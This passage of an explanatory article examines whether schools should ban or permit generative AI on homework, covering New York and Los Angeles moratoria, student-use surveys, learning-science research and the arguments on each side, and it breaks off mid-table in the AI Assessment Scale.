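# Banning or permitting AI in homework: assessment design and what students learn

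## What homework is for and what schools now allow

Homework is work that teachers set for students to do outside class, anything from a page of sums to a university essay. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, students have had a tool that can do much of it for them. ChatGPT and its rivals are generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction. Some schools and universities prohibit these tools on homework and others permit them, usually with conditions. A third approach is to change assignments and tests so that less depends on what students do at home.

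The disagreement over AI in homework is partly about facts. Supporters of a ban mostly believe that students who do their homework with AI learn less. Opponents reply that this depends on the assignment, that schools can't enforce a ban on work done at home, or that a test without AI no longer resembles anything students will do as adults. Researchers can check much of this, and several studies published in 2025 and 2026 try to. But people also misunderstand each other because they have different purposes for homework in mind.

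### Practice and evidence

*Practice work* is homework that a teacher sets so that students learn by doing it, whatever grade it carries. *Evidence work* is work whose grade the school uses to certify what a student can do. Most graded homework is both. In a first-year physics course, for example, weekly problem sets might count for 20% of the course mark and a final exam for the other 80%. Students learn the method by working through the problems, including the ones they get wrong, and the university counts their scores toward the mark that certifies what they can do.

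One finished page used to serve both purposes tolerably well. A correct, fully worked solution was hard to get without doing the problem, so a teacher who saw the page could infer that the student had practised. That inference was never certain, because students copied from friends, had help from parents and in some cases paid for answers. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 15% of students in a December 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND still used homework-help sites such as Chegg and Course Hero. Friends may refuse to help and an answer site may not have the answer, but a chatbot will attempt almost any assignment within seconds.

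The 20% weight on problem sets can also hide a loss of learning. In an invented example, a student who does the problem sets alone scores 70 on them and 70 on the exam, for a course mark of 70. If AI does the problem sets instead, the student might score 100 on them but, for lack of practice, only 62.5 on the exam. The course mark would still be 70 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 62.5), although the student has learned less. If the problem sets counted for half the mark, the exam score could fall to 40 and the course mark would still be 70. Giving the problem sets no weight would make the full loss show in the course mark, but it would also remove one of the main reasons students do them.

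A rule about AI in homework matters much more for a 16-year-old than for a 7-year-old, because homework can give older students a fair amount of practice. Education Week (2026), drawing on the Center for Public Education, gives the limit as 1.5 to 2.5 hours a night for high school students and less than an hour for middle schoolers. For younger children, the informal rule is ten minutes per grade level, or 20 minutes in 2nd grade, and some experts would assign them no homework at all.

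### What students do with AI, and how researchers measure the result

How much practice a student loses depends on what the student asks the AI for. *Delegation* means having AI produce the answer or text that the student submits, as when a student pastes in a physics problem and copies out the solution. *Tutoring use* means asking AI for explanations, hints or feedback while doing the work oneself, as when a student gets stuck halfway through the problem and asks why a term in the equation has a minus sign.

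Much real use falls between these. Heather Schwartz, who co-wrote the RAND survey, worries about what she calls first-draft thinking, when a student faces a blank page or an unstarted problem and has to work out how to begin. She told Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, that a chatbot may explain very well how to proceed and still remove that step. In her view, some tutoring use also reduces learning, a claim that experiments would have to test because definitions can't settle it.

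Most of those experiments measure *unaided performance*, or what a student can do without AI. Whether they should is a dispute about *validity*, which is how well evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. A perfect score on a take-home problem set may be decent evidence that a student can get correct solutions with a chatbot, but poor evidence of what the same student could do in an exam hall.

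Researchers usually report effects in *standard deviations* (SD), because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, this gain equals 3 points.

### From prohibition to required use

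The physics teacher can choose from several rules. Under *prohibition*, students may not use generative AI on the problem set at all. A school can apply the same rule to a whole course or to every course. *Conditional permission* allows some uses and forbids others, and often requires disclosure. For example, a student may ask a chatbot for a hint but may not submit its solution, and must add a line describing the help they got. Under *open use*, students may use AI however they like, and the teacher grades what they submit. Under *required use*, the teacher makes AI part of the assignment, for example by handing out a chatbot's solution to problem 4 and asking students to find the mistake, or by setting a project that nobody could finish without the tool.

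A rule can also apply either to assignments, limiting what students may submit wherever they did the work, or to equipment, limiting what they can open on the school's laptops, network and accounts. News reports call both "AI bans", but their effects on homework are very different, because a student can obey an equipment rule and still have a chatbot write every essay at home.

Orange County Public Schools in Florida, the eighth-largest district in the United States, has a rule about assignments. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the district's summer 2026 policy lets students use AI for research but bars them from submitting graded work that AI produced. The policy permits AI conditionally, with the limit set roughly at delegating the work to it. The two largest districts have instead chosen rules about equipment.

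### New York and Los Angeles

Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City had blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that the blocks were short-lived: by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to embrace the tool, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was looking into a more permissive policy.

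In March 2026 New York City proposed guidelines that sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Hundreds of parents testified against the draft, and in June Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels conceded that it had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city announced a much stricter replacement, a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) through 8th grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

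New York City's public schools allow high school students limited, supervised use of AI. All high school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its appropriate uses. At most 50,000 students, about 5% of the city's total, may join one of five pilots, in which a trained teacher supervises all use of an approved tool. A class using Quill, a reading and writing tool, spends no more than 15 minutes a week on it. The official policy, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, mentions homework only once, in its entry for Edia, a mathematics coach that students use for 20 minutes a week, in class only and "never homework".

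The policy has exceptions for assistive technology, English learners and career programmes, where a course may require students to use certain AI tools. New York's school system therefore has a moratorium, conditional permission and a small amount of required use. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

Los Angeles made its change on the same day, but far less formally. Senior administrators told a school board committee that generative AI was now blocked for all students on district devices, which the board members had not known. One of them, Kelly Gonez, had believed that the previous year's policy still applied, which let older students use AI after lessons in digital literacy. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that the administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a unanimous board vote in June to limit screen time.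 The moratorium covers every grade, an estimated 378,000 students, for the 2026–27 school year. The district enforces it with software that blocks generative AI tools on students' school laptops and tablets, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

Neither New York nor Los Angeles has a rule about using AI on a phone at home. New York's policy covers the software that schools provide to students. In Los Angeles, the chief academic officer told the committee that the district had no policy yet on devices it does not own, although staff can track what a student does on a personal device while logged into a school account. Ross (2026), in the newsletter commentary *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that students can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own devices and accounts. A teacher in either city can still forbid AI on a particular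 essay. Students might not obey, but that instruction, unlike the moratorium, would apply to the homework.

These two moratoria are therefore not trials of banning AI in homework. If test scores in New York rise or fall by summer 2027, the cause could be less AI in lessons or the new screen-time limits introduced in the same package, and the change would show little about how students used AI for homework. The city is setting up a coalition of students, parents, educators and outside experts to study the moratorium and the pilots, with recommendations due in April 2027.

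### Other districts, the states and Washington

Most American districts have more permissive or vaguer rules than this. In his August survey of district rules, Mills Rodrigo found that many districts had published principles and lessons on AI, left classroom decisions to teachers, and said little about use at home.

Chicago encourages students to treat approved tools as a "co-pilot" and to double-check their output. Its list of approved products omits ChatGPT and Claude. Houston lets students under 14 use pre-approved tools in class under staff supervision, and older students can use approved tools if a parent consents and the teacher agrees. It has also arranged with OpenAI to give students an education version of ChatGPT. In Miami-Dade, the school board asked for a tiered framework in August 2025. A year later, the district had given its high school students Google's Gemini but had published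 no rules on how to use it.

A few smaller districts have moved towards bans, mainly for young children. Katy, outside Houston, banned generative AI tools for students up to 6th grade in July 2026, and Haddonfield, New Jersey, did so up to 2nd grade in August. Under the ten-minute rule, these children have at most an hour of homework a night, so the bans probably affect lessons far more than homework. But pressure for wider bans is growing. By the end of August, half of the candidates for the Chicago school board had pledged to limit AI further, including through a three-year moratorium.

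A 2025 US executive order, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth", encourages schools to teach with and about AI but leaves decisions about homework to them. It puts resources into AI training for teachers, sets up a task force and directs the National Science Foundation to favour training that expands the use of AI. Thirty-five states have official guidance or policies on AI in classrooms, and a smaller number require schools to adopt their own policy. In universities, instructors usually set the rules, so a student's rules may differ from course to course.

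### How many students use AI, and how many have permission

The most quoted figures come from *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), which reports on RAND's December 2025 survey. RAND questioned 1,214 people (MeriTalk SLG, *AI use for homework jumps*) aged 12 to 29 who were enrolled in the 2025–26 school year (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises*, 2026). Of these students, 62% used AI for homework, up from 48% in May 2025. Most of the increase was among students below college level. The share rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers. Among high schoolers, it rose from 49% to 60% according to Prothero, or to 63% according to K-12 Dive.

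Only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said that their school permits them to use AI for homework, K-12 Dive reported. Comparing these numbers with the 62% figure for AI use doesn't show how many students are breaking the rules, because the 62% includes college students and the permission figures do not. More importantly, only about a third of middle and high school students said their school had a rule on AI in homework at all. The rest said that there was no rule, that they did not know of one, or that it depended on the teacher. A student whose chemistry teacher allows chatbots and whose English teacher forbids them would probably not answer that "my school" permits AI, but might be following both teachers' instructions.

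K-12 Dive did not print the exact wording of the question, which affects how to interpret these figures. If the figures on permission and on schoolwide rules come from the same question, roughly a quarter of these students (a third, less the 7% to 9%) were under a schoolwide rule that forbids or restricts AI. If they come from separate questions, even that estimate is unsupported. Either way, a low rate of permission is weak evidence of widespread prohibition, because most students in late 2025 knew of no schoolwide rule.

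Staff were often no better informed. Mills Rodrigo cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of educators called their district's AI policy unclear, and a 2026 Gallup poll in which 18% of teachers had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Walker, 2026) reports an NPR/Ipsos poll in which more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI.

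"Using AI for homework" also covers delegation and tutoring use. According to CSBA, the purposes students most often gave RAND were getting a better explanation of an assignment (38%), brainstorming (35%), looking up facts (33%) and drafting or revising writing (33%). Getting an explanation appears to be tutoring use. Drafting could be either, depending on whether the sentences in the final essay are the student's or the AI's. Only 45% of students said that getting direct answers to homework counts as cheating, and 80% said that using AI to understand an assignment does not.

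A newer survey asked more directly whether students use AI to get answers. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 for the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026). Zimmermann's *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* reports that seven in ten used AI for schoolwork, and 63% of those used it to get an answer. That is about 44% of all teenagers. Of these figures, it is the closest to a measure of delegation, but it may overstate it, since some students may get an answer only to check their own. The Pew Research Center found lower overall use, with 54% of teenagers having used chatbots for help with schoolwork, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. All the surveys put use at half of teenagers or more, but they differ in date, ages and wording, so the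 gaps between them are weak evidence of trends.

Many of these students think the habit is bad for them. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) reports that in RAND's December survey, 67% thought relying on AI for school damages their ability to think critically, up from 54% ten months earlier. Schwartz cautions that believing this does not prove it. RAND also found heavier use among students who had no such worry and whose schools allowed AI. That correlation does not show whether permission encourages use or widespread use leads schools to give up forbidding AI.

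RAND's next survey, of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers, found that AI use was still rising in 2026, and unevenly. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) reports that higher-income parents use AI more than lower-income parents do and encourage their children to use it more, which is contributing to an income gap in teenagers' use of AI for school. Blocking AI on school laptops could widen that gap, because it most restricts students who have no other computer at home.

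## The case for prohibiting AI in homework

The best-known campaigns against AI in schools, such as the New York and Los Angeles moratoria, concern products that schools provide. Some campaigners also want to keep AI out of homework. *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* (Friedler and Turner Lee, 2025) called on schools to immediately ban students from using generative AI for essays, homework, study help and coding projects, from elementary school to university, except in classes about AI itself. The Canadian petition *Pause on Generative AI in BC Schools* demands a two-year pause covering homework and lessons.

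Teachers, parents, officials and researchers have each supplied parts of the argument for prohibition. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Students learn from homework by doing the mental work themselves.
2. AI lets them hand in good homework without that work, at almost no cost.
3. Students, especially young ones, can't reliably choose the harder path when an easier one is always open.
4. Schools should therefore keep AI out of homework while students build the foundations of a subject.

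The evidence for the three premises differs a good deal in strength.

### Learning through effort

Kamar Samuels, New York City's schools chancellor, gave the popular version of this argument when he announced the city's moratorium. He said children learn best by wrestling with hard problems, getting them wrong and trying again. He added that this struggle "isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning" (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

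In a newsletter post on students' independent use of AI, the University of Virginia psychologist Daniel Willingham (2026) points out that nobody wants to read the papers students write, and that their solutions to maths problems have no practical value. Teachers set this work because it exercises abilities such as combining sources, building an argument and judging what a reader already knows. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches public policy, makes the same point with a comparison. In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, he says that a forklift is a sensible way to move heavy things at work, but that it makes no sense to have a robot lift your weights at the gym.

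Research in cognitive psychology supports part of the case for prohibition. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of research on the difference between learning and performance. *Performance* is what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, such as the number of correct answers on tonight's problem set. *Learning* is the relatively permanent change that lets a student remember the method months later and use it on a new problem. Either can improve without the other, and the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

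Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, demonstrated one such case with 120 undergraduates. Each student read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. They spent seven more minutes rereading one passage, and another seven writing down all they could remember of the other, with no feedback. A third of the students took a final recall test five minutes later, a third after two days and a third after a week. These are the shares of each passage's ideas that they recalled:

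| Delay before the final test | Passage they reread | Passage they practised recalling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students remembered a passage they had reread better than one they had practised recalling when tested the same day, but worse on later tests. After a week, they scored 0.83 SD higher on the passage they had practised recalling, although they had spent the same time on both. Psychologists call this the *testing effect*. It is surprising because rereading showed students the whole passage again, whereas they recalled only about 70% of it on the practice test.

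Roediger and Karpicke offer several explanations of why recalling a passage, though slower, teaches more than rereading it. One is that recalling is practice at exactly what the later test requires. Another is that it may add connections to what the student already knows, which leave more routes back to the memory. Bjork calls conditions like this, which make practice harder but improve later memory, *desirable difficulties*.

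Reading a chatbot's worked solution is much like the second reading in the experiment, because the solution is complete and easy to follow, and the student never has to produce the next step. A student who pastes it in without reading it gets even less. But the experiment tested memory for short factual passages, and Roediger and Karpicke recommended frequent testing "at least in fact-based courses". They also suspected that the effect is strong only when students get a good deal right. The experiment doesn't show that an hour of struggling with a physics problem teaches more than ten minutes with a good explanation, and only experiments with AI itself can show how much students lose by skipping that hour.

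### A cheap way around the effort

Students had ways of avoiding this effort before ChatGPT. Jabari Brisport, a New York state senator and former middle school maths teacher, recalled at the same press conference that Photomath arrived in the late 2010s. Students could photograph a problem and get the answer and all the steps to write out. He said teachers had no guidance on what to do about it.

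Willingham thinks AI tools are worse for teachers than calculators or Google Translate were. Teachers could remind students that they wouldn't have the older tools in the classroom test, which gave them a reason to practise. He thinks no classroom test demands the same thinking as a ten-page paper, so for many teachers the paper was the only way to make students do that thinking.

Friedler, a computer science professor, reports that some students in her third-year course, in which they build modern AI systems, stared at blank screens with no idea how to begin. She blames their reliance on AI coding tools in introductory courses, and says colleagues elsewhere call this the "junior-year wall". This is one teacher's observation, and she doesn't say how many students were affected or compare them with earlier years. She also wrote in November 2025 that the tools weren't advanced enough to help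 with third-year assignments. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so students like these might now complete those assignments without having learned what the introductory course was meant to teach.

The arguments so far concern students who have AI do their homework for them. Supporters of a complete ban, rather than a rule that allows hints and explanations, also need a reason to distrust AI as a tutor. Willingham argues that beginners don't know enough to ask good questions, so the chatbot makes their vague requests more specific and steers them towards a polished product, and they accept its suggestions. He limits this argument to students using general chatbots on their own and says that software built for teaching is a different matter.

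### Whether students can choose the harder path

Willingham expects that some students would, some of the time, use a chatbot only in ways that help them learn, but he thinks that relying on this is "asking a lot of human nature". Many teachers seem to agree. In the NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker reports, 55% said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. Lora (2026) reports in *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools* that Lee Krempel, who teaches 12th-grade English in Baltimore, explains the research on relying too much on AI to his students but also requires pen and paper for many assignments.

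Interviews with university students support the premise up to a point. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students on an introductory programming course that allowed some uses of AI. Twelve said both that they valued learning through effort and that AI tempted them to avoid it. Five of the 13 used AI in ways they thought were harming their learning. One, who routinely pasted error messages into ChatGPT and used the code it returned, described the result as "more knowledge, but less skill". In *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) heard similar accounts from 19 computing students. Many felt guilty or ashamed about using AI but kept using it, and some described the habit in the language of addiction.

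But seven of the 13 engineering students limited their own use of AI. One used it only to check syntax, and another only to check work after a serious attempt. Tran and colleagues conclude that their interviews complicate the assumption that students need outside constraints. Students who volunteer for an interview about motivation may well have more self-discipline than their classmates, so this doesn't prove that most students could do the same.

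Evidence on younger students is thinner, although the premise is mostly about them. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) examined what adolescents typed to an AI tutor. Among the 96 who made at least one request, about 75% of requests were for help with understanding and 25% were for the AI to do the task. These figures are provisional, because an AI sorted the messages and people were still checking the results. The students had also just stated their learning goals, which few do before starting homework. Even 25% is a substantial share, since one request can be enough to finish an assignment.

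Students who want to learn may still study badly if they can't tell which practice is working. In a second experiment, with 180 undergraduates, Roediger and Karpicke asked students how well they would remember a passage in a week. Those who had read it four times were more confident than those who had read it once and practised recalling it three times (4.8 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). A week later, the rereading group remembered 40% of the passage and the recall group 61%. The recall group had spent longer on the passage, so this experiment tests the method less cleanly than the first, but the students' predictions still ranked the two groups in the wrong order. A student who follows a chatbot's explanation easily and feels ready for the exam could be making the same mistake.

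### What happens when classmates use AI

Even students with perfect self-control might want a ban, because what their classmates do affects them. Suppose homework counts for half the mark in a course, the exam counts for the other half, and the top fifth of the class get an A. Without AI, a typical student scores 80 on both. If she has AI do her homework, she scores 100 on it but, for lack of practice, 70 on the exam, and her overall mark rises from 80 to 85. She moves up the class if she is the only one who does this, but if everyone does, the ranking stays the same and everyone scores ten points lower on the exam. Each student is better off using AI whatever the others do, yet the whole class would be better off if everyone obeyed a ban.

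Students describe this pressure. One of the engineering students complained that people who used AI could get a higher grade for less effort, and asked, "why put in this much effort?" In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at a liberal arts college, some students said they had started using AI because they feared being at a disadvantage to classmates who used it. Ben Riley (2026), who writes the newsletter Cognitive Resonance, says students often tell him they don't want to be, in his phrase, "played for chumps". He calls the result a "cognitive race to the bottom".

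The argument depends on how much homework counts toward the final mark. If it counted for 20% instead of half, the student in the example would lower her mark from 80 to 76 by delegating, so she would have no reason to do it for the grade. The pressure to delegate is therefore greatest where take-home work carries a lot of weight, as it often does in writing courses.

A ban might also work without full obedience, if students mainly copy what they think is normal. *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (2026) treats AI use as a coordination problem, in which each student can have good reason to follow a widespread habit even if another habit would teach them more. One of Tran's interviewees said he would feel much more drawn to AI if he thought 90% of the class used it, but he felt no pressure at his actual guess of about 50%. A rule that kept use at half the class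 might be enough for him, but it would make things worse for the students in the earlier example, because those who obeyed would lose marks to those who didn't. The fairness of a ban, as well as its effect on learning, therefore depends on how far schools can enforce it.

### All students or only beginners

Supporters of prohibition disagree about which students it should cover. Friedler and Turner Lee want it at every level of education. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) also covers schools and colleges, and calls the technology in its current form "corrosive to the agency of students". Others want a ban only for younger students. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wants to ban student-facing AI in elementary schools, according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026). New York's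 mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended his city's cutoff at the end of 8th grade by comparing AI with a kitchen. He said a 6-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, but a 16-year-old is mature enough to learn.

A third option is Willingham's rule that students should use AI only for things they already know how to do well. This would let an engineering student skip long multiplication but bar a beginner in algebra from using software that does algebra. A handout from Caltech's teaching centre similarly advises that students should often learn foundational skills without AI until they are fluent, at least where they will later need those skills without it. In practice, this would mean prohibiting AI in introductory courses and loosening the rules later.

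A 19-year-old who has never programmed is as much a beginner as a 13-year-old starting algebra, so age alone is a poor guide to who still needs the practice. The interviews by Tran and colleagues support a limit based on experience somewhat better than one based on age, since several of the students who restrained their AI use had programmed before, while the heavier users were mostly new to programming.

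### Pointless tasks and stuck students

Students learn little from effort on a task that doesn't practice anything worth learning. One student in the liberal arts college survey wanted to spend "as little time as possible" on work they considered ineffective, and some homework surely deserves little time. Willingham accepts this for chores that only support the main work, like the engineer's long multiplication.

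Defenders of a ban can reply that a teacher should drop a pointless task for everyone, rather than leave each student to decide what to delegate to AI. Students may also misjudge which tasks are pointless. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which people who kept studying a word list after they could recall all of it, doubling their total number of rounds, remembered more of it up to 28 days later. Repetition that feels useless can therefore be useful. This doesn't show that every worksheet is useful, and a ban doesn't improve a bad one.

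The objection that a ban leaves some students stuck is harder to answer. Five of the 13 engineering students said AI relieved the frustration of being stuck, and about 12% of the coded responses in the college survey described using it as a tutor when other help was unavailable. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, a 2026 paper on AI in proof learning, discusses what the researchers Koedinger and Aleven call the *assistance dilemma*: too little help can leave students stuck, and too much can replace the thinking they need to do. The testing effect does not justify leaving students stuck, because Roediger and Karpicke's students succeeded at most of what they practised.

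Some AI help may avoid both problems. *HelpCoach* (2026) reports that a tool for guiding students towards targeted requests improved their retention by 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect. One participant liked being able to get unstuck and still learn. A school with a ban can offer teachers' office hours or start difficult homework in class, but students with nobody to ask at home would still lose more from the ban than those with a parent who can help. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that technology has particular benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. New York made exceptions for both groups. If supporters of prohibition also exempt well-designed tutoring tools, as Willingham's argument would allow, their position becomes a strict form of conditional permission.

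### Acting before the evidence is in

Campaigners disagree about what researchers know. The British Columbia petition says there is already enough evidence of serious harm. Riley agrees, relying mainly on a study of about 27,000 Chinese secondary students that found lower exam scores among those who took up AI. Friedler and Turner Lee say nobody yet knows whether all generative AI use hurts learning, but that education is too important to wait for an answer.

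The precautionary argument for a ban can hold without proof of harm, but only if wrongly banning AI would do less damage than wrongly permitting it. That is plausible for a 12-year-old, who may find it hard to catch up on a lost year of algebra but could learn to use a chatbot at 16. It is less plausible for a student who has no other tutor, or for one close to starting a job that involves AI.

The child-advocacy group Fairplay wants AI companies to bear the burden of proof. Its statement, *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), lists conditions that products should meet during a five-year pause, including that they improve learning without doing students' thinking for them. Emily Cherkin, a teacher who signed the statement, compares schools with a children's hospital, which would never prescribe an untested drug just because it had "the potential" to save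 lives. The comparison is imperfect because schools don't control the chatbots on students' phones the way a hospital controls the drugs its patients receive.

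## The case for permitting AI in homework

Supporters of permission argue that if schools can't control phones and students are going to use AI at home whatever the rule says, teachers should show them how to use it well. Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, write that "banning AI is not a productive or tenable approach", since students will meet the technology in many parts of their lives. But they want limits. Leon Furze, a former secondary school English teacher, thinks teachers should set the boundaries and give their reasons, so that students hear "you shouldn't because…" instead of "thou shalt not".

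### Unequal help at home

Some students who get stuck on a physics problem at home can ask a parent or a tutor, and those who have neither can ask a chatbot. Schools generally let parents and tutors explain homework, so a ban on AI removes the cheapest source of personal help and leaves the expensive ones. This is probably the best argument for permitting AI. It is strongest where students obey the ban, because those who ignore it still get help from AI.

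Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity, made a similar argument about New York's moratorium. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026), he said that children from middle- and upper-income families would learn to use AI regardless, and that poor children "will be the ones who will suffer". In England, ministers want AI to do some of the work of private tutors. In *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, the UK government promises schools such tools by the end of 2027.

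Help was unequal before AI, and not only by income. The Sutton Trust's *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), a survey of about 3,000 pupils aged 11 to 17 in England and Wales, found that 30% of those in the best-off households had ever had private tutoring, against 23% in the worst-off. The differences by place were larger, at 45% in London against 27% in the rest of England, and 33% in urban areas against 19% in rural ones. In deprived areas, 65% of Black pupils had had a tutor, compared with 43% of Asian pupils and 10% of White pupils. These figures count a month of tutoring the same as five years. They also leave out private schools and any help from parents, so the full gap between rich and poor is probably wider than seven points.

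In some places students lack books as well as tutors. In *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (2025), one teacher uses AI to give students examples and practice material because they have few textbooks. Another has students use it to fill the gaps in a government-issued science textbook that covers only "the bare minimum".

Whether AI narrows these gaps depends on what one measures. In a randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in task performance between people with more and less education. But this gap was measured with AI available, and the researchers warn that AI does not "equalize fundamental abilities". If the same holds for homework, permitting AI could bring students' homework marks closer together without narrowing the gap in their unaided performance.

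A common reply to the equity argument is that confident, capable students gain most from AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested a similar claim with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days studying large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except tools like it. The ChatGPT group did better on average on the exam afterward. Its advantage did not vary detectably with students' grades or prior knowledge, but it did vary with how well they wrote requests to the AI and checked its answers. Beginners who lacked these skills gained much less than beginners who had them.

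On this evidence the reply is half right, since the students who gained most were good with chatbots but did not necessarily have high grades. But the finding is less reliable than it sounds. The students were studying AI itself, so those who were good with chatbots may have had a head start that they wouldn't have in history. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it. Anand and Idan also describe the crucial skill as self-assessed in one place and inferred from behaviour in another, so it is hard to know what they measured.

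As a simple remedy, some of the beginners using ChatGPT received a roadmap of topics in a sensible order. They scored 45% on the exam, against 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Requiring a fourth hour of study a day made no difference.

Other students may not use the help at all. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, a commentary from Stanford, cites two randomised trials in which 40% to 47% of students never used the AI platform they had access to. The others averaged two to five minutes a week. In *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, Chantler-Hicks reports that experts commenting on England's AI tutoring plan called the evidence on AI tutoring "in its infancy".

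RAND's finding that higher-income parents encourage their children to use AI more supports Brizard's fear that poorer children will fall behind if schools withdraw the tools. It also suggests that permission alone could widen the gap, because students whose parents already guide them would make better use of the tools. The equity argument is therefore stronger for permitting AI and teaching students how to use it than for permitting it alone.

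### Learning to use AI in the open

Supporters of permitting AI also want schools to teach *AI literacy*, which means knowing what AI tools can do, where they go wrong and when to work without them. Marcinek (2026), in *We Can Limit AI Without Leaving Kids Unprepared*, supports much of New York's moratorium but worries that schools will "quietly hand that responsibility to families with very different capacities". Many supporters add that adult work now involves AI.

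A school can teach AI literacy without allowing AI on homework, as New York's high schools do in their two compulsory lessons, so the need for literacy alone doesn't justify allowing it. Furze adds that homework is where students use AI with nobody watching. If the rules seem arbitrary, he argues, many students will break them and teachers will find it harder to tell who did. He prefers the slogan "don't be sorry, just declare it", which Benito Cao adapted from Australian border control for an article in Times Higher Education.

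Suppose a student asks a chatbot why Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, and the answer confuses this with the abolition of slavery itself in 1833. If the student can show the teacher the conversation, the teacher can point out the mistake and explain how to check for similar ones. Under a ban, the student has reason to delete the conversation, and the teacher sees only a wrong date in an essay.

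Permission doesn't guarantee that students will be open about using AI. Perkins and colleagues cite research in which students were reluctant to declare their use even when it was allowed. Furze concedes that someone new to a subject may believe a chatbot's false statements or let it do too much of the work of learning. Teachers would most need to see how these beginners use AI.

### Students with disabilities and students working in a second language

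Some students rely on software for tasks their classmates do without it, such as reading or writing. Perkins and colleagues warn that blanket bans on technology create unnecessary barriers for students with disabilities. They want staff to distinguish assistive technology from tools that would undermine the assessment. In their example, a writing class does a supervised exercise by hand, and students who need support get a scribe or a simple electronic tablet with a keyboard.

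In *Beyond Scales*, Furze reports a concern from Sue Sharpe of Deakin University that the distinction is harder to draw when the assistive tool itself contains AI. Students who get permission to use technology in an otherwise technology-free test also risk being accused of exploiting the rules. They would not have to justify needing the tool if everyone could use it.

When students work in a second language, how much practice they lose by using AI depends on the subject. A recent arrival who reads English slowly might ask a chatbot to explain a history question in Spanish, and would lose little history practice. If the same student wrote an English composition in Spanish and had the chatbot translate it, the student would miss the practice in writing English that the assignment was meant to provide.

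Schools can meet many of these needs with exemptions, as New York does, so the accessibility argument doesn't rule out a ban for everyone else. But an exemption only helps a student whose difficulty the school has recognised.

### Traffic lights, scales and disclosure

When AI is permitted conditionally, someone has to tell students the limits. *Traffic-light rules*, like those New York drafted in March 2026, mark each use of AI as allowed (green), forbidden (red) or dependent on circumstances (yellow). *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) reports that New York made translation green, grading red and research yellow. The rules were little help with homework, since officials were still working out whether and how students could use AI on it, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

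The AI Assessment Scale takes a different approach and gives each assignment a level. Furze and colleagues published the first version in 2023, also in traffic-light colours. They later dropped the colours, partly because red made AI-free work look bad and green made heavy AI use look good, though they accept that colours may be clearer for younger students. These are the five levels of the current version, from Perkins, Furze and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale*:

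| Level | What students may do |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Work entirely without AI, in a controlled environment |
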